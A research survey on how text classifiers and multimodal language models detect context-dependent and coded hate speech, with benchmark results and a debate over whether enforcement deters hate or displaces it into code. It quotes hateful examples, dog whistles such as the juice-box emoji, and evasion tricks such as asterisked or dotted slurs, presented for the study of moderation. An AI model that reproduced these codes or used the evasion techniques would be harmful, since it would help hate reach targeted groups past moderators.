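# Multimodal language models and context-dependent hate: what they detect, and whether detection drives hate into coded forms

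## What context-dependent hate is and how software looks for it

Context-dependent hate is hateful content whose hostility depends on more than its words. The words may read as a compliment or a joke, while the attack comes from the picture beside them, from who is posting, or from something readers already know. Context can also make a post harmless, as when someone repeats an abusive sentence to condemn it. Social media platforms receive far more posts than people can check, so they rely on software to find the hateful ones, and for years much of that software processed only text. Platforms can also use multimodal language models, which process images as well as text and can follow a written policy. Researchers disagree about how much more hate these models catch. They also disagree about whether better detection leads people to post less hate (deterrence) or to move to wording, pictures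 and sites where detection is weaker (displacement).

### Hate speech, explicit and implicit

International human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech, according to the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech*. The UN's working definition covers any communication that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent, gender or another identity factor. Images, memes, gestures and symbols all count. The definition covers more than incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence, which international law does prohibit.

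Platforms write their own rules on hate. Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads bans direct attacks on people based on race, ethnicity, caste, religion, national origin, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability or serious disease, which it calls "protected characteristics". The policy mostly doesn't cover attacks on concepts and institutions, so users can normally mock a religion's doctrine but not dehumanise its followers. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) analyses 20 definitions, of which 18 come from research, platform rules and official documents and two were written by chatbots. Almost all include a form of communication, a target, some problematic content and a characteristic of the target that motivates the attack. Only some mention that hate can be implicit, and leaving this out matters when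 software has to apply the definition.

Definitions of hate speech share a common core, an attack on people for a protected characteristic, but each platform and legal system draws the line around it differently. Much detection software instead measures toxicity, which *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) describes as a wider category of rude, disrespectful or unreasonable behaviour. For example, a vicious comment about somebody's cooking is toxic without being hate speech.

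Explicit hate uses openly hostile words or images, such as slurs or threats. Implicit hate is expressed through stereotype, irony, allusion or code instead. Some writers call it latent hate, and *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) uses "latent" in its title and "implicit" in its text to mean the same thing. The researchers collected tweets from American hate groups and their followers and sorted the implicit ones into six forms: grievance on behalf of white people, incitement to violence, claims of inferiority, irony, stereotypes and misinformation, and veiled threats. One of their examples of irony is a tweet expressing mock horror that Disney will have to hire Americans, which contains no hostile words but works as a jibe for readers who take "Americans" to mean white people.

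Coded language consists of innocent-looking words or symbols that carry a hostile meaning for those who know the code. *Cracking the Code* (2025) finds the same six techniques in Chinese and English data: irony, metaphor, pun, argot (the private slang of a group), abbreviation and idiom. A dog whistle is coded language that the general public reads as harmless but an in-group recognises as hostile. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "soy", which usually refers to a bean but in some online circles mocks a man as weak and effeminate, typically for liberal politics. Anyone challenged for using it can claim to have meant the bean. Political opinion is not on Meta's list, so a moderator would still have to decide whether mocking a man as effeminate makes it hate speech. Once the wider public has learnt to read a code, it is still coded language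 but no longer works as a dog whistle.

### What a post's meaning can depend on

Implicit hate and context-dependent hate overlap but are not the same. A slur that its targets have reclaimed is explicit in wording but may be harmless in context. A plainly stated stereotype can be implicit hate even though readers need almost no context to recognize it.

The simplest context is an accompanying image. Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) did not want to print real hate prominently, so *The Hateful Memes Challenge* illustrates this with an example that is merely mean, the sentence "love the way you smell today" over a photograph of a skunk. Neither the sentence nor the photograph is insulting by itself, and with a picture of roses the sentence becomes a compliment. If "you" were replaced with the name of an ethnic group, the skunk version would be hate speech.

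The speaker matters most with slurs. Members of a targeted group sometimes use a slur with pride among themselves, while the same sentence from an outsider is abuse. Meta allows slurs used self-referentially or in an empowering way if the intention is clear, and may remove the post if it is not. Applying that rule requires knowing who wrote the sentence.

The meaning of a post can also depend on the conversation around it. The reply "send them all back" is advice under a customer's photograph of badly stitched shoes, but under a news story about families from one country settling in a town, it is a call for expulsion on the basis of national origin. Conversation also separates hate from counter-speech, in which people repeat hostile phrases to challenge them.

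Brook and Markov (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, distinguish the surrounding conversation from background knowledge, which consists of facts about the world that the thread doesn't state. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues quote a sentence asserting that a person's worth correlates with the amount of melanin in their skin. The sentence names no group and uses biological terms, so only a reader who knows that melanin darkens skin will recognise it as racism.

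Recognizing some hate requires cultural knowledge that some societies share and others lack. Meta lists references to Dalits as menial labourers among the harmful stereotypes it removes. Dalits stand at the bottom of South Asia's caste hierarchy, and telling a Dalit colleague to go back to sweeping the streets invokes that history, but a moderator outside South Asia might take it for ordinary snobbery. Meta also treats certain words as proxies for a protected group in particular places.

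Meanings also change over time. A joke about a cough in a Chinese restaurant would have come across differently in 2018 than in the spring of 2020. An earlier version of Meta's policy specifically banned claims that people with a protected characteristic were spreading the novel coronavirus, but the current version no longer contains that clause. The policy still lists a period of heightened tension, such as an election or a conflict, as one sign that an attack on a religion or institution may endanger the people associated with it. Coded language becomes outdated too, because, as Kruk and colleagues point out, dog whistles evolve to stay covert.

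### How a text classifier works

A text classifier is a model that scores messages after training on text that people have labelled. *Policy-as-Prompt*, a paper from Spotify (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), describes the usual process. Staff turn the platform's policy into guidelines, and annotators use these to mark a large set of messages as violating or not. Because annotators disagree, projects often collect several opinions per message. ElSherief and colleagues had three workers label each tweet and took the majority view. They then used 60 per cent of the messages for training, 20 per cent for tuning and 20 per cent for the final test. During training, the software converts each message into numbers, computes a score, compares it with the human label and adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce the error, repeating this many times. Engineers then use the test messages,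 which play no part in training, to estimate how well the finished model will do on new ones.

The best-known classifier of this sort is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run since 2017 and will close after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. A website sends it a comment and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) interprets a score of 0.6 as six raters in ten calling the comment toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reject that interpretation because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection in which half the texts were toxic, unlike a real comment section. If they are right, a score of 0.8 does not mean that a comment on a live website has an 80 per cent chance of being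 toxic.

Software that scores comments acts on them only after someone chooses a threshold. The Coral Project's commenting tool *talk plugin toxic comments* rejects any comment that scores above 0.8 by default, according to its documentation. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also rejects more innocent comments. Platforms can also choose gentler actions than rejection. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a moderation label on the social network Bluesky may take a post down, hide it from feeds, place a warning in front of it or appear as a badge.

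A classifier that reads only the caption gives the skunk meme the same score as a post with the same caption and a picture of roses. At any threshold it flags both posts or neither, so it must get one of them wrong. More training data cannot fix this, because the classifier never receives the pictures, which are the only difference between the posts. Posts without text get no score at all. *Collective moderation* had to leave out 17,384 tweets, some because they consisted solely of an image and others because they were in languages that Perspective did not support.

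Platforms have partial remedies. Character recognition can extract the words printed on a meme, but not the scene behind them. A separate image classifier can score the picture. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) documents that Bluesky uses a commercial classifier called Hive, whose scores trigger labels at fixed thresholds, such as 0.96 for self-harm. But a picture of a skunk and its caption are each harmless on their own, so separate detectors can both pass the meme. Brook and Markov instead have a language model describe the picture in words, then pass the description to a text classifier. That can work, but only because a different model has already processed the image.

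The same limit applies to any other context missing from the input. For example, Perspective gives identical text the same score regardless of who wrote it, whom it addresses, or what the community's norms are.

### How a multimodal language model does the same job

A large language model acquires its general knowledge by predicting the next word across enormous quantities of text. A multimodal one (the term "vision-language model" is also common) converts an image into numerical units that it processes together with those for words, so the skunk and the caption enter a single calculation. Because the model can follow instructions, a platform need not train it on labelled examples of each violation. Staff write the policy into the prompt, the input that the model works from, and change the rules by editing it. Palla and colleagues call this policy-as-prompt. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning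 for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) puts the set-up formally. The prompt *q* joins three pieces,

$$q = \text{concat}(\text{Instruction},\ \text{Policy},\ \text{Content}),$$

and the model estimates $P(y=1 \mid q)$, the probability that the content violates the policy. A text classifier estimates $P(y=1 \mid \text{text})$ instead. Its policy lies buried in the weights that training produced, so a new rule usually calls for new labels and another round of training.

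Majumdar and colleagues wrote a prompt for moderating Bluesky posts. It assigns the model the role of an expert content moderator, then gives it Bluesky's community guidelines and a list of labels, including one for discrimination against protected groups, with a note on telling hate speech from satire, commentary and vigorous criticism. The full policy text is about 3,000 words long (Meta's is over 26,000). The prompt then presents the post's text and image together and instructs the model to return a single label, or a code for "no moderation", with a confidence rating from 1 to 5. A second prompt asks for an explanation of two or three sentences and verbatim quotations of the policy passages behind the decision. Because the model writes its explanation after giving the label, the explanation is better treated as a justification than as a record of how the model reached its decision. Unlike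 a bare score such as 0.83, it still gives a human reviewer reasons to check.

A prompt can give the model context beyond the picture. The template in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* includes the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. But Majumdar and colleagues presented each post without its thread, so the model would have had nothing to indicate whether "send them all back" referred to shoes or people.

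A drawback of this flexibility is that small changes to a policy's wording or layout can alter the decision on an unchanged post, according to *Case as Judge* (2026). Palla and colleagues give the example of replacing paragraphs with bullet points.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose a test set contains 100 posts, of which 10 are hateful, and the software flags 8 posts, of which 6 are hateful. That makes 6 true positives (TP), 2 false positives (FP), which are harmless posts that the software has over-flagged, and 4 false negatives (FN), the hateful posts it missed. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are truly violating, and recall is the share of violating posts that the software flags:

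$$\text{Precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{6}{8} = 0.75 \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{6}{10} = 0.60$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{Precision} \times \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision}+\text{Recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75+0.60} \approx 0.67$$

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. If 10 of 100 posts were hateful, software that flagged all 100 would have perfect recall, a precision of 0.10 and an F1 of 0.18. Many researchers report macro F1, which averages the F1 for hateful posts with the F1 for harmless ones. Precision also falls as prevalence, the share of all posts that are violating, falls, even if the software doesn't change.

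Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, here 94 out of 100. It makes software look better than it is when hate is rare, because a program that flagged nothing would still score 90 here. Kiela and colleagues could reasonably report accuracy because half of the memes in their test set were hateful.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen hateful post a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Because AUROC does not depend on any one threshold, two systems with the same AUROC can treat users very differently if one platform sets its threshold at 0.5 and the other at 0.9.

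## Four positions on detection and its side effects

Measures such as precision and recall show how well software sorts a fixed set of posts, but they do not predict what people will write once a platform uses that software to remove posts. The debate over hate detection therefore involves two questions, what the software finds and how people respond.

How well the models detect hate and whether detection drives it into coded forms are separate questions. Someone could expect the models to work very well and still expect determined people to invent codes that defeat them, or think the models overrated and still believe that ordinary removals, triggered by a plain text classifier, discourage most offenders. CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that monitors antisemitism online, expresses both hope and worry in its reply to the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content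 Moderation* (2026), a call for comments from the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. In a statement when CyberWell published its recommendations, its chief executive, Tal-Or Cohen Montemayor, called AI an "unprecedented opportunity" for platforms to enforce their own rules and described antisemitism as constantly evolving through codes meant to evade automated detection.

The two questions affect each other in practice. If enforcement pushes people from slurs towards pictures and allusions, a platform that detects only slurs will record a fall in hate even if hate has not fallen. A tool that can process pictures then becomes more useful for both removing and counting hateful posts.

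Few people defend the older tools. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, the moderation tool on the live-streaming site Twitch, and found that it missed up to 94 per cent of hateful messages on some datasets. When they added slurs to those messages, AutoMod removed all of them. People disagree about how much better the newer tools are at detecting hate.

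### Multimodal models close much of the gap

Majumdar and colleagues make the most developed case for general-purpose models. They argue that existing moderation systems match patterns and apply fixed rules, so they fail on posts that need interpretation. A vision-language model is trained on text and images from across the internet, which gives it what they call a "rich world model". It has already learned to associate skunks with bad smells, so it has a chance of handling the skunk meme even if nobody has labeled insulting pictures of skunks and no annotator has seen that combination of image and text.

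Majumdar and colleagues also argue that platform policies have become too long for any human moderator to keep in mind for every post, whereas a platform can put the whole policy into the model's prompt each time. X's policy runs to about 9,400 words and TikTok's to about 10,600. They divide a policy into what it prohibits, why, and how moderators should apply it, including the exceptions. The rules for applying it matter a lot because a short definition of "intolerance" doesn't specify where the platform draws the line. In their tests, models given only such a definition applied it too broadly and flagged far more posts than human annotators did. Adding the detailed rules reduced the flagging. On this view, vague instructions cause some of the over-flagging, and a platform can reduce it by writing better ones.

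Majumdar and colleagues also see the ease of editing a prompt as a potential advantage, but they leave open how models respond in practice when a policy changes.

Meta (2026) has taken a similar position as company strategy. In March it announced that it would move content enforcement to more advanced AI over the next few years, in each area once the new systems consistently outperformed its current methods. According to Meta, these systems cover languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, up from around 80 languages, and can adapt to niche subcultures and to changing code words, emoji meanings and slang. Meta listed successes against scams, impersonation, stolen accounts and sexual solicitation, but none against hate. Success with scams may not carry over to hate, because a fake shop can be identified by its strange web address and implausibly low prices, while a dog whistle usually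 has nothing comparable to check.

If this position is right, a general model with a good enough policy and no special training on hate should beat systems built to detect it. Its advantage should be largest on posts whose hostility comes from the picture or from widely shared knowledge. Editing the policy should also shift the model's decisions in the intended direction.

### General models are not enough

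Sharma and Patil (2026) argue in *Small Cues, Big Consequences* that a meme's meaning often depends on one small detail, such as a word, a gesture or a symbol in the background. One harmless meme in their collection puts the words "shoot them" over a picture of boys holding video game controllers. If the boys held real guns, the meme would be a call for violence. A model that processes the image and caption only as a whole can easily miss such a small difference. Sharma and Patil therefore trained a specialised classifier that matches individual words to individual patches of the picture, and they found that trained classifiers still beat leading general models on a set of COVID-19 memes.

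They also object to the cost. The general models they tried used between about 270 and 1,400 tokens per meme (tokens are the units of text and image for which providers charge), and Sharma and Patil conclude that using such models across the internet is "infeasible". That conclusion depends on prices, which change. A platform could also save money by running a cheap classifier on everything and sending only the doubtful posts to the expensive model. But this works badly for coded posts. The cheap classifier rates them as harmless, so they may never reach the model that could have detected them.

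Sharma and Patil acknowledge that, despite its specialised training, their own classifier may do poorly on memes that depend on what a particular community knows, because it is built on an existing image-and-text model whose weights they left unchanged. The classifier is better at detecting small details than at interpreting obscure ones.

CyberWell's doubts are mostly about that kind of knowledge. One of its examples is an AI-generated video of Adolf Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the text "- 6 million" followed by a juice box emoji. The emoji stands for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A model might flag that video because of Hitler and Auschwitz alone, but it would have much less evidence if the same emoji appeared in a comment under a Jewish user's holiday photograph. Another example is an Arabic post that praised a terrorist attacker, with dots between letters to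 get past automated moderation.

CyberWell wants platforms to keep using language models, but with subject experts helping to train and evaluate them on real examples, testing that covers dialect, slang and irony, and human review of difficult cases, particularly after violent incidents. CyberWell has a stake in this advice, since it works with platforms and is turning its own expertise into datasets and evaluation tools for them. But the Oversight Board shares the concern, and lists sarcasm, humour and coded language among the things language models struggle with. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals but urged Meta to publish its test results from different cultures and conflict zones.

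In *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, ECNL, a civil society group that works on law and civic freedoms, points out that most platforms adapt a foundation model built by another company. A blind spot in one such model can therefore reappear on many platforms at once, and a code that gets past one of these platforms might get past all of them. ECNL sees promise in smaller models that communities build for themselves. It cites evidence that these do comparably well at translation and judging sentiment, but both tasks are easier than recognising a local insult.

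Missing context can lead to over-flagging as well as missed hate. *Take the Power Back* (2026) cites earlier research in which automated systems missed hate against marginalised groups while removing counter-speech and reclaimed slurs. Moving the threshold can't fix both errors. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises *Guardian* interviews in which Meta employees said that, since the company's shift to AI, its systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than humans and found 10 per cent more violations. Both accounts could be true, since an average over all languages and types of violation can hide poor results on hate in smaller languages.

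Majumdar and colleagues argue against specialisation because the safety-trained models they tested did worse than the general models they were built from. However, developers train such safety models mainly to screen conversations with chatbots, not to moderate social media. The result is therefore evidence against using a chatbot filter on Bluesky, but it gives little evidence about how a classifier trained on thousands of memes would perform.

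The sceptics' distinctive prediction is that the advantage of general models shrinks as the necessary knowledge becomes less widely shared, from famous symbols to the private jokes of one forum, and from English to languages with little text online. Where that knowledge is least shared, labelled examples and expert advice should help more than a larger general model. The sceptics also expect wrongful removals to fall disproportionately on the people the rules are supposed to protect, because they are the ones who quote abuse to answer it.

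### Detection displaces hate

According to the displacement argument, removing a post makes one way of expressing contempt harder but doesn't remove the contempt, so people who still want to express it will look for a form that the platform doesn't catch. Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025), in *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, describe aggressors who deliberately misspell slurs or replace them with innocent words, in a "cat-and-mouse game" with moderation. They cite a milder example from ordinary swearing, where people write "ducking" to avoid censorship. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) uses the common name for such wording, algospeak, and describes it as developing in direct response to moderation.

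The strongest reason to expect this cycle to continue is that evading detection takes much less work than catching up with it. A user can invent a new spelling in seconds, but the platform has to notice it, work out what it means, decide whether it breaks the rules and update its software, all without removing innocent uses of the same word. Even if a detector caught every current code, users would invent new ones.

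However, each move into code should lose the writer some of the audience, at least for a while, because the message has to get past the detector and still make sense to readers. A code that only six people know is safe from detection but reaches only those six. If it spreads widely enough to matter, outsiders can learn it too, including the people who write the platform's policies.

A displacement rate expresses how far the argument goes:

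$$\text{Displacement rate} = \frac{\text{new coded hateful posts}}{\text{explicit hateful posts that people gave up}}$$

Suppose stricter enforcement leads a group of users to give up 100 explicit posts a week and write 80 new coded ones. The rate is 0.8, and the group posts 20 fewer hateful messages a week. At a rate of 1, enforcement has changed only the wording, and above 1 it has increased the number of hateful posts. The formula covers only the shift into code, so posts that people move to another website have to be counted separately.

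Researchers who describe evasion mostly claim only that it happens, not that the rate is near 1. Ali and colleagues propose a detector that keeps updating its word list by looking for words that people use in the same way as known slurs, and they don't conclude that detection is futile.

This position differs from the others in its prediction about timing. Coded posts should increase soon after a platform tightens enforcement, and in the same accounts that lost explicit posts. New spellings should cluster around the words that the platform blocks, and people should use fewer of them on sites that hardly moderate. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) looked for the first of these patterns by examining what users wrote after the gaming platform masked their messages. It focused on users with at least seven masked messages and on rule-breaking of every kind. That is a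 sensible way to find evasion, but it can't show how common evasion is among ordinary users, or whether people who post hate behave like people who swear or share phone numbers.

### Enforcement deters

On the opposing view, most people who break a platform's rules are not determined to get a particular message out. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) studied Facebook comments in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Cheng worked at Meta). They suggest two ways in which deletion reduces rule-breaking. One is through its effect on the commenter, who receives a warning and, after a repeated offence, a day's suspension. These commenters broke the rules less often over the following four weeks, while the amount they commented gradually returned to normal, so they seemed willing to keep talking within the rules.

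Deleting a comment also affects the other people in the conversation. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found fewer violations by other participants in short threads. Facebook gives other users no sign that it has deleted a comment, so they can't be learning from someone else's punishment. More likely, they never saw the provocation and so never answered it. The finding fits earlier work suggesting that incivility spreads from comment to comment, although Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that studies of this effect disagree.

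Supporters of the displacement view can object that the study measured success by how often Facebook's systems later hid or deleted a person's content, so someone who switched to coded language would appear to have reformed. The study also covered the rules on violence and incitement, among adults in the United States writing in English. People who threaten someone in anger may be easier to deter than people with a settled hatred of a group.

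The effect on bystanders is harder to explain as evasion, because they received no warning and so had no new reason to disguise their language. But the affected threads also became shorter, and fewer comments would mean fewer violations even if nobody had become more civil.

Unlike the displacement view, this position predicts that hate will fall even when readers who know the codes count the hate in all later posts by the same people. It also predicts less hate from users whom the platform never sanctioned. It doesn't depend on very good detection, since even a mediocre classifier that deletes some posts and warns their authors should do some lasting good.

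Displacement and deterrence can both happen on one platform. A committed propagandist may respond to a deletion by adopting a new code, while someone who posted in anger may calm down. The question is then how much hate comes from each group, which matters more to a platform than whether evasion exists.

### The cruxes

Six disagreements separate the four positions. The first three concern detection and the others concern how people respond to it.

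1. *Where the gain comes from.* Multimodal models differ from text classifiers in several respects at once, since they process the picture, bring general knowledge and follow a written policy. If a small classifier trained on images and text does equally well, the picture is doing most of the work, and the case for general models weakens. A fair test would give several kinds of system the same posts and take away one advantage at a time.

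2. *Whether models can use context beyond the post.* Majumdar and colleagues list the missing threads in their test as a limitation. Optimists expect that a platform can simply add the thread and the author's profile to the prompt. Sceptics reply that a model with all of this in front of it may still not know what a juice box means.

3. *Whether the gains survive on a live platform.* Hate is rare in ordinary traffic, posts arrive continuously, and every decision costs money. Performance on a fixed collection may not carry over, and tests on a real stream of posts, with independent checks on what the system removed and what it missed, would show by how much it drops.

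4. *What causes coded hate.* The displacement view assumes that people use codes to get past moderation, but they may have other reasons. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Matthias J. Becker on the Launch of Digital Hate Review*, the linguist Matthias Becker describes codes and indirect speech as part of how hate appears in politically moderate settings. A writer there may be avoiding the disapproval of neighbours and colleagues rather than a deletion. If that motive dominates, stricter detection won't create much coded hate, and looser detection won't get rid of it.

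5. *What enforcement does to the total.* This is the dispute over the displacement rate. Settling it requires a count of coded posts, and of posts on other sites, before and after a change in enforcement, with a comparison group that the change did not affect. The platform's own detector can't do the counting, because evasion consists of the posts that it misses.

6. *Whether detectors can adapt faster than codes change.* Meta says that its newer systems keep up with shifting code words, and Ali and colleagues think that regular updating can do much of the job. *Take the Power Back* describes the opposite tendency, in which a detector loses accuracy as language and social norms move on. Speed changes what displacement means in practice. If a platform learns a new code within days, people may still invent the next one, but each code will have little time to find an audience.

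## Do multimodal models catch what text classifiers miss?

### What the text filters miss

Text filters often miss hate that contains no slurs, though they catch slurs well. Shukla and colleagues measured this on Twitch in the winter of 2024–25, using private streams that no other user could see. One automated account posted more than 107,000 comments, a second recorded those that appeared, and a third recorded those that AutoMod, Twitch's moderation tool, held back. The comments came from four research datasets. Two consisted mainly of implicit hate: tweets that ElSherief and colleagues had gathered, and ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups that the language model GPT-3 wrote. The third contained social media posts that people had rated for offensiveness, and the fourth contained messages that annotators had written to fool classifiers.

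With every discrimination filter at its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22 per cent of the hateful comments. It caught 41 per cent of the messages designed to fool classifiers, 19 per cent of the posts that all the raters had called offensive, and only 6 or 7 per cent of each of the two implicit collections. Stricter settings barely helped; on the tweets, AutoMod caught 5.3 per cent at its mildest active setting and 6.4 per cent at its strictest.

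To find out what triggered AutoMod, Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive posts that it had let through and checked by hand that none contained a slur. They then replaced the name of the targeted group in each post with a slur for that group and changed nothing else. AutoMod caught all 110. The stereotype in each post stayed the same, so AutoMod caught the posts because of the added slur.

AutoMod did just as badly on harmless text. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, wrote supportive or educational sentences around 20 sensitive phrases, and AutoMod blocked 89.5 per cent of them at a mid-level setting and 98.5 per cent at the strictest. It was also easy to evade. Replacing some letters of a sensitive word with asterisks cut its catch rate from 100 to 4 per cent, although it still caught most disguised versions of the best-known racial slur.

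Hartmann and colleagues found a milder version of the same weakness in five commercial services, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw (the Perspective API). In 2024 they sent each service four collections of text, each half hateful and half harmless, and compared the results with human labels. Perspective missed 21 per cent of the hateful texts in Civil Comments, a collection of long comments with mostly explicit abuse, and 75 per cent of those in ToxiGen. Amazon missed 8 per cent and 52 per cent. The published miss rate for OpenAI on ToxiGen is 33 per cent, but its accuracy and false-alarm rate imply about 54 per cent. Google's service missed fewer hateful texts than most, but it flagged 58 per cent of the harmless texts in Civil Comments. Of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, half of them harmless, it marked 385 as toxic.

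Part of this failure comes from thresholds. Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful ToxiGen sentences, yet its AUROC was 0.83, so it usually scored a hateful sentence above a harmless one. Many hateful sentences therefore scored relatively high but still fell below the cut-off.

Neither audit involved pictures, and one shows that some of the possible improvement doesn't depend on them. Shukla and colleagues gave seven general language models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters (internal weights), the text of Twitch's guidelines and a balanced sample of 10,000 comments. With no training on the task, the models had higher recall and F1 than AutoMod.

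### Hateful Memes, from 2020 to 2026

Kiela and colleagues built the Hateful Memes benchmark in 2020 so that a system would have to use the picture and the caption together. Where they could, annotators made a hateful meme harmless by replacing only its picture or only its caption. A text classifier can't distinguish two memes with the same caption, as in the skunk example, and an image classifier has the same problem when the picture is repeated.

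Early systems did poorly on a task where guessing would give about 50 per cent accuracy. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 57.1 per cent for BERT, a small language model that researchers often train as a text classifier. An image-only model got 52.3 per cent, and a model that combined text and images got 65.1 per cent.

By June 2026 the figure had reached 82.0 per cent, in Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*. They trained an open multimodal model with 8 billion parameters on the memes' labels and on explanations of those labels, which brought it to 77.0 per cent. Adding finer labels, such as the type of attack, raised this to 78.1, and adding step-by-step reasoning written by a larger model raised it to 79.2. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for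 good outputs, then raised it to 81.2. Because the model had been drifting towards very short reasoning, they also rewarded it for reasoning at sufficient length, which brought it to 82.0.

On the same memes, small text-only classifiers scored 63 to 64 per cent. A program that called every meme harmless would score 62.5 per cent, because 1,250 of the 2,000 memes in the test set are harmless. Despite apparent progress in the six years since 2020, small text classifiers still get almost no useful information from these captions.

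*Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) reported 83.5 per cent with a 7-billion-parameter model. The two records aren't strictly comparable, because they come from different test sets. Xu and colleagues' average F1 scores are nearly the same whether or not they weight the two classes by size, which suggests that their test set is split almost evenly between hateful and harmless memes. Giving the same answer for every meme would score only about 50 per cent on that set, so 83.5 is a bigger improvement over a constant answer than 82.0 is on the other set. The 1.5-point gap is also within the range of chance for test sets of one or two thousand memes.

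The model that set the record of 83.5 per cent scored 63.4 per cent before any training on the task, and 75.6 per cent after training on labels alone. Xu and colleagues reached 83.5 by first training it on background knowledge, which software agents had looked up in Wikipedia for each training meme, and by finishing with extra training on the memes about which it was least certain. When asked to write an explanation before its answer, the model scored 72.0 per cent, which was worse than when it was trained to answer directly.

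Multimodal models do much better than text classifiers on memes built to defeat those classifiers, but most of their advantage in these experiments appeared only after training on similar memes. Larger general models do better than smaller ones without that training. GPT-4.1, prompted to reason step by step, reached 74.1 per cent on Kmainasi and colleagues' set, well above the 62.5 per cent floor but well below the trained 8-billion-parameter model.

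### What happens when the parts and the whole disagree

A single accuracy figure can't show whether a model combined the picture with the text or reacted to something offensive in just one of them. H-VLI, a benchmark that Sun and colleagues released in March 2026, makes it possible to tell by giving each post separate labels for the text alone, the picture alone and the two together. Each label has two possible values, so there are eight patterns, which they sort into three groups. The counts below come from the test set and leave out six posts that a provider's interface rejected.

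| Group | Text alone | Picture alone | Together | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | harmless | harmless | harmless | 361 |
| Easy | harmless | hateful | hateful | 40 |
| Easy | hateful | harmless | hateful | 126 |
| Easy | hateful | hateful | hateful | 192 |
| Normal | hateful | harmless | harmless | 119 |
| Normal | harmless | hateful | harmless | 169 |
| Hard | harmless | harmless | hateful | 99 |
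| Hard | hateful | hateful | harmless | 66 |

One of the Normal posts shows a transphobic meme with a caption that condemns it as violence wrapped in hate speech. One of the Hard posts pairs a photograph of cheerful people with a caption about weeds in the white roses. The caption alone could be about gardening, but together with the photograph it compares people who aren't white to weeds.

Every Normal post is harmless, and 99 of the 165 Hard posts are hateful. A program that flagged every post would therefore score 0 per cent on Normal and 60 per cent on Hard, while one that flagged none would score 100 per cent and 40 per cent. A high score in only one of these groups may just reflect how readily a model flags posts.

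Programs between these extremes follow a simple line. If a program flags a share *p* of posts at random, its expected scores are

$$\text{Normal} = 1-p, \qquad \text{Hard} = 0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p.$$

A model that scores 40 per cent on Normal has flagged 60 per cent of those posts. Flagging at random at that rate would score 52 per cent on Hard, so a score well above that suggests that the model is responding to how the parts combine.

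Another useful baseline is a program that flags every post with a hateful part, and no others. It would score 100 per cent on Easy and 0 per cent on both Normal and Hard, but 61 per cent on the whole test set, because most of the posts are Easy. So a score on Hard far below 40 per cent is a sign that a system is judging the text and the picture separately.

The table gives the scores Sun and colleagues report for a plain yes-or-no judgement, alongside the Hard score that random flagging would produce at the same Normal score. The "debate" rows use a procedure explained below.

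| System | Easy | Normal | Hard | Hard, if flagging at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, text only | 73.3 | 85.5 | 39.6 | 42.9 |
| BERT plus an image model | 75.8 | 84.8 | 38.5 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 39.5 | 61.5 | 52.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 94.9 | 31.8 | 12.4 | 53.6 |
| GPT-5 | 93.6 | 50.7 | 24.8 | 49.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.1 | 61.3 | 78.1 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o with debate | 89.6 | 77.1 | 78.8 | 44.6 |
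| GPT-5 with debate | 92.6 | 87.2 | 69.1 | 42.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with debate | 87.5 | 74.0 | 79.4 | 45.2 |

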